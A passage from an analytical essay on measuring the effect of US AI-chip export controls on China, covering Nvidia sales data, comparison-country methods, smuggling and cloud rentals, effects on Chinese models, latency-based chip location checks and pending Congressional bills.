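The October 2023 rule shows why a study must also run long enough to capture any recovery. In the quarter that ended in January 2024, China's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage", according to Fortune (2024). It recovered to about 13% after the H20 went on sale. A study that stopped in January 2024 would have found that the share had fallen by about three-fourths, but a year later it was down by only a third.

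Revenue recovered much more than computing power. At the average prices of the time, 13% of Nvidia's revenue spent on H20s bought about as much computing power as 5% spent on H800s. A study therefore needs separate accounts for the number of chips and for their quality:

$$\text{gap in H100e} = \text{gap in number of chips} \times \text{gap in H100e per chip}$$

In the 19% calculation with B200s, the gap is 1.4-fold in the number of chips and 17-fold in the computing power of each chip, so counting only units shipped would miss nearly all of the effect. Such calculations require sales figures by chip model, which Nvidia doesn't publish regularly.

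Epoch AI estimates sales by model and quarter, but with wide intervals. Its estimate of A800 sales in the first quarter of 2023 is 29,250, with a range of about 22,000 to 38,000. That is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a 10% decline. Epoch AI also converts Nvidia's financial quarters to calendar quarters by assuming steady sales within each one, which blurs a sudden stop. Nvidia's financial quarters are therefore better for studying April 2025.

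The method can show how much the decision reduced H20 sales, but researchers can't find the effect on China's total without also knowing whether buyers switched to Huawei, smugglers or foreign data centres. The available quarterly figures for Huawei are too coarse to show a jump in Ascend sales after April.

### Comparing China with other countries

Another approach compares China's growth with that of countries that faced no restrictions. If both would have grown at the same rate without the controls, the effect is:

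$$\text{effect} = \ln\frac{\text{China after}}{\text{China before}} - \ln\frac{\text{others after}}{\text{others before}}$$

For example, if deliveries to China halved while deliveries to the other countries doubled, the formula gives a fourfold loss for China.

Comparison countries are hard to choose. Malaysia and Singapore are natural choices by location, but Chinese companies rent chips there and smugglers route chips through both. When a Chinese company moves a chip from Shenzhen to Johor, China's count falls and Malaysia's rises, so the comparison counts the move twice and exaggerates the effect of the controls. The same problem exists in a milder form everywhere, because when chips are scarce, one that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer.

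Japan, Germany or South Korea would be better comparisons, perhaps in a weighted average that matches China's imports before October 2022. Such an average would need several years of earlier data by country of final use. Epoch AI's imports data start in 2022, which leaves only a few quarters before the first controls. A researcher could use customs records for earlier years, but they rarely separate AI chips from other server parts. None of these countries had an AI industry of China's size either, so the assumption of equal growth would remain weak.

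### What the controls were supposed to change

The controls can succeed at one aim while failing at another. If Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they have more computing power, but Huawei has fewer foreign customers. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* argues that whether the controls work depends on the objective and the measure of success.

The accounting above mainly measures China's stock of chips. It is much less informative about military use, because a military laboratory needs few chips compared with a company that serves millions of users. A thousand H100s would be 0.04% of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The controls could cut the national total by 90% and still leave the armed forces with as much computing power as they want. Testing whether the controls limit military use would require finding out who uses the chips and for what.

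Procurement records like those C4ADS (2026) collected identify some buyers with military ties. To find out whether the controls reduced such purchases, researchers would also need the same records for the years before the controls and for unrestricted products.

Sales of AI services abroad are easier to observe. Researchers could track the foreign revenue of Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, or the number of Chinese chips in foreign data centres. Neither measure would capture foreign companies that download a Chinese model and run it on their own Nvidia chips, which the controls don't prevent.

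### Scarce chips and competitive models

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) is the best-known attempt to judge several of these aims separately. It reaches different conclusions about China's chipmaking, its models and its sales of AI infrastructure.

The essay concludes that the controls on chipmaking worked. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale. With more such machines and state support, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. This is a reasoned guess, which the essay supports with an estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is four times higher, but most of the dies in Huawei's chips probably came from TSMC, so the larger number barely weakens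 the conclusion about Chinese factories.

The essay also finds that the controls have severely affected Huawei's infrastructure business abroad. It found only one announced deal to export Ascend chips, for 3,000 chips to Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. But even without controls, Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia's better-established software.

The essay finds that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models. Chinese laboratories were at worst fast followers on standard benchmarks, even though they complained constantly about chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024. He said the problem was the bans on chip shipments. Hudson Institute testimony cites similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent.

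Companies' behaviour supports their executives' complaints of a chip shortage, though executives may exaggerate one to excuse delays or win subsidies. DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Since then, companies have ordered millions of workstation cards and paid triple the earlier price for H200 servers, so the idle chips in state-owned data centres are evidently of little use to them.

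Serving a popular model takes far more chips than a single training run, so a company can be short of chips and still train a good model. This suggests measuring the effect of the controls both by benchmark scores and by how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models, for example by looking at usage limits, waiting times and prices.

Competitive Chinese models are also not evidence that chips were unimportant. Epoch AI found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, appeared only in January 2024. DeepSeek trained its earlier models on H800s that it could buy legally in 2023, so their quality reflects the weak 2022 rule more than the stricter one that replaced it. Later models may have used rented chips. *US reviews China's remote access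 to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to such rentals, and that a US agency was mapping them by August.

A proper test would compare how much computing power each Chinese model needed, which chips supplied it and how many months the model trailed the best American one. If Chinese laboratories with good access to Nvidia chips trailed by much less than similar laboratories without it, chips would be a likely cause of the difference. Few laboratories publish enough data for this comparison, and those with the most chips usually also have the best engineers.

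How much a measured delay matters depends on how long the AI race lasts. Brookings argues that strict controls make less sense if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) isn't close. A lead of a few months might be decisive in a short race but matter little over twenty years, while Nvidia's lost sales would keep growing.

### Reports on sales and customers

Better data on smuggled and rented chips would do the most to narrow the estimate of China's total. In ChinaTalk's account, the range for each spans around 1.2 million H100e, compared with about 540,000 for domestic production and 175,000 for lawful purchases. Publishing licensed shipments by chip and quarter would therefore barely narrow the total, but it would improve studies of individual decisions and take little work because exporters already have the numbers.

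Information about cloud customers would narrow it much more. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served firms based in China, and none would say. ChinaTalk recommends a "know your customer" rule, like the one the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, that would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor or restrict AI chips and rates monitoring through cloud companies as feasible in the near term. These companies already record chip types and hours of use for billing. A customer could still split its work among several providers or move to a country that doesn't require reporting. Aggregate figures would be enough to measure total Chinese use, so companies could report it to the government without publishing customers'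 names.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks would help with smuggling. In the method that Ansari considers most practical, a server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance can't be more than:

$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network could also have delayed it.

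Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could answer the challenges. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from a computer near the server, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected can't answer. The checks also wouldn't cover older chips that lack suitable hardware.

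Inspectors could estimate smuggling by choosing 1,000 chips at random from those sold to companies in South-East Asia and trying to find each one. If 50 were missing, about 5% of all the chips sold to those companies would be missing, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The true margin would be larger because whole racks tend to disappear together. The survey could still replace the guess about the detection rate that present estimates depend on. Some missing chips could be in other countries or in storage, so the result would be an upper limit on diversion to China from the companies surveyed.

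### Bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips. These options would produce data of very different quality, because a smuggler can sign a false statement much more easily than fake a signal showing that a chip is in Malaysia.

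The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

The bill may soon become law. On 9 December 2026 it was in the House's final version of the annual defence policy bill, and Congress was on track to pass new export controls within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The package also contains the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses licences for those chips by default, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly prevent the administration from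 reversing that policy, and probably won't cause a visible break in the sales data when it takes effect.

The Remote Access Security Act, which addresses rentals, is not among the three bills. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips in American data centres, which the Commerce Department has allowed under both Biden and Trump. A location check on one of those chips would correctly show that it had never left the United States.
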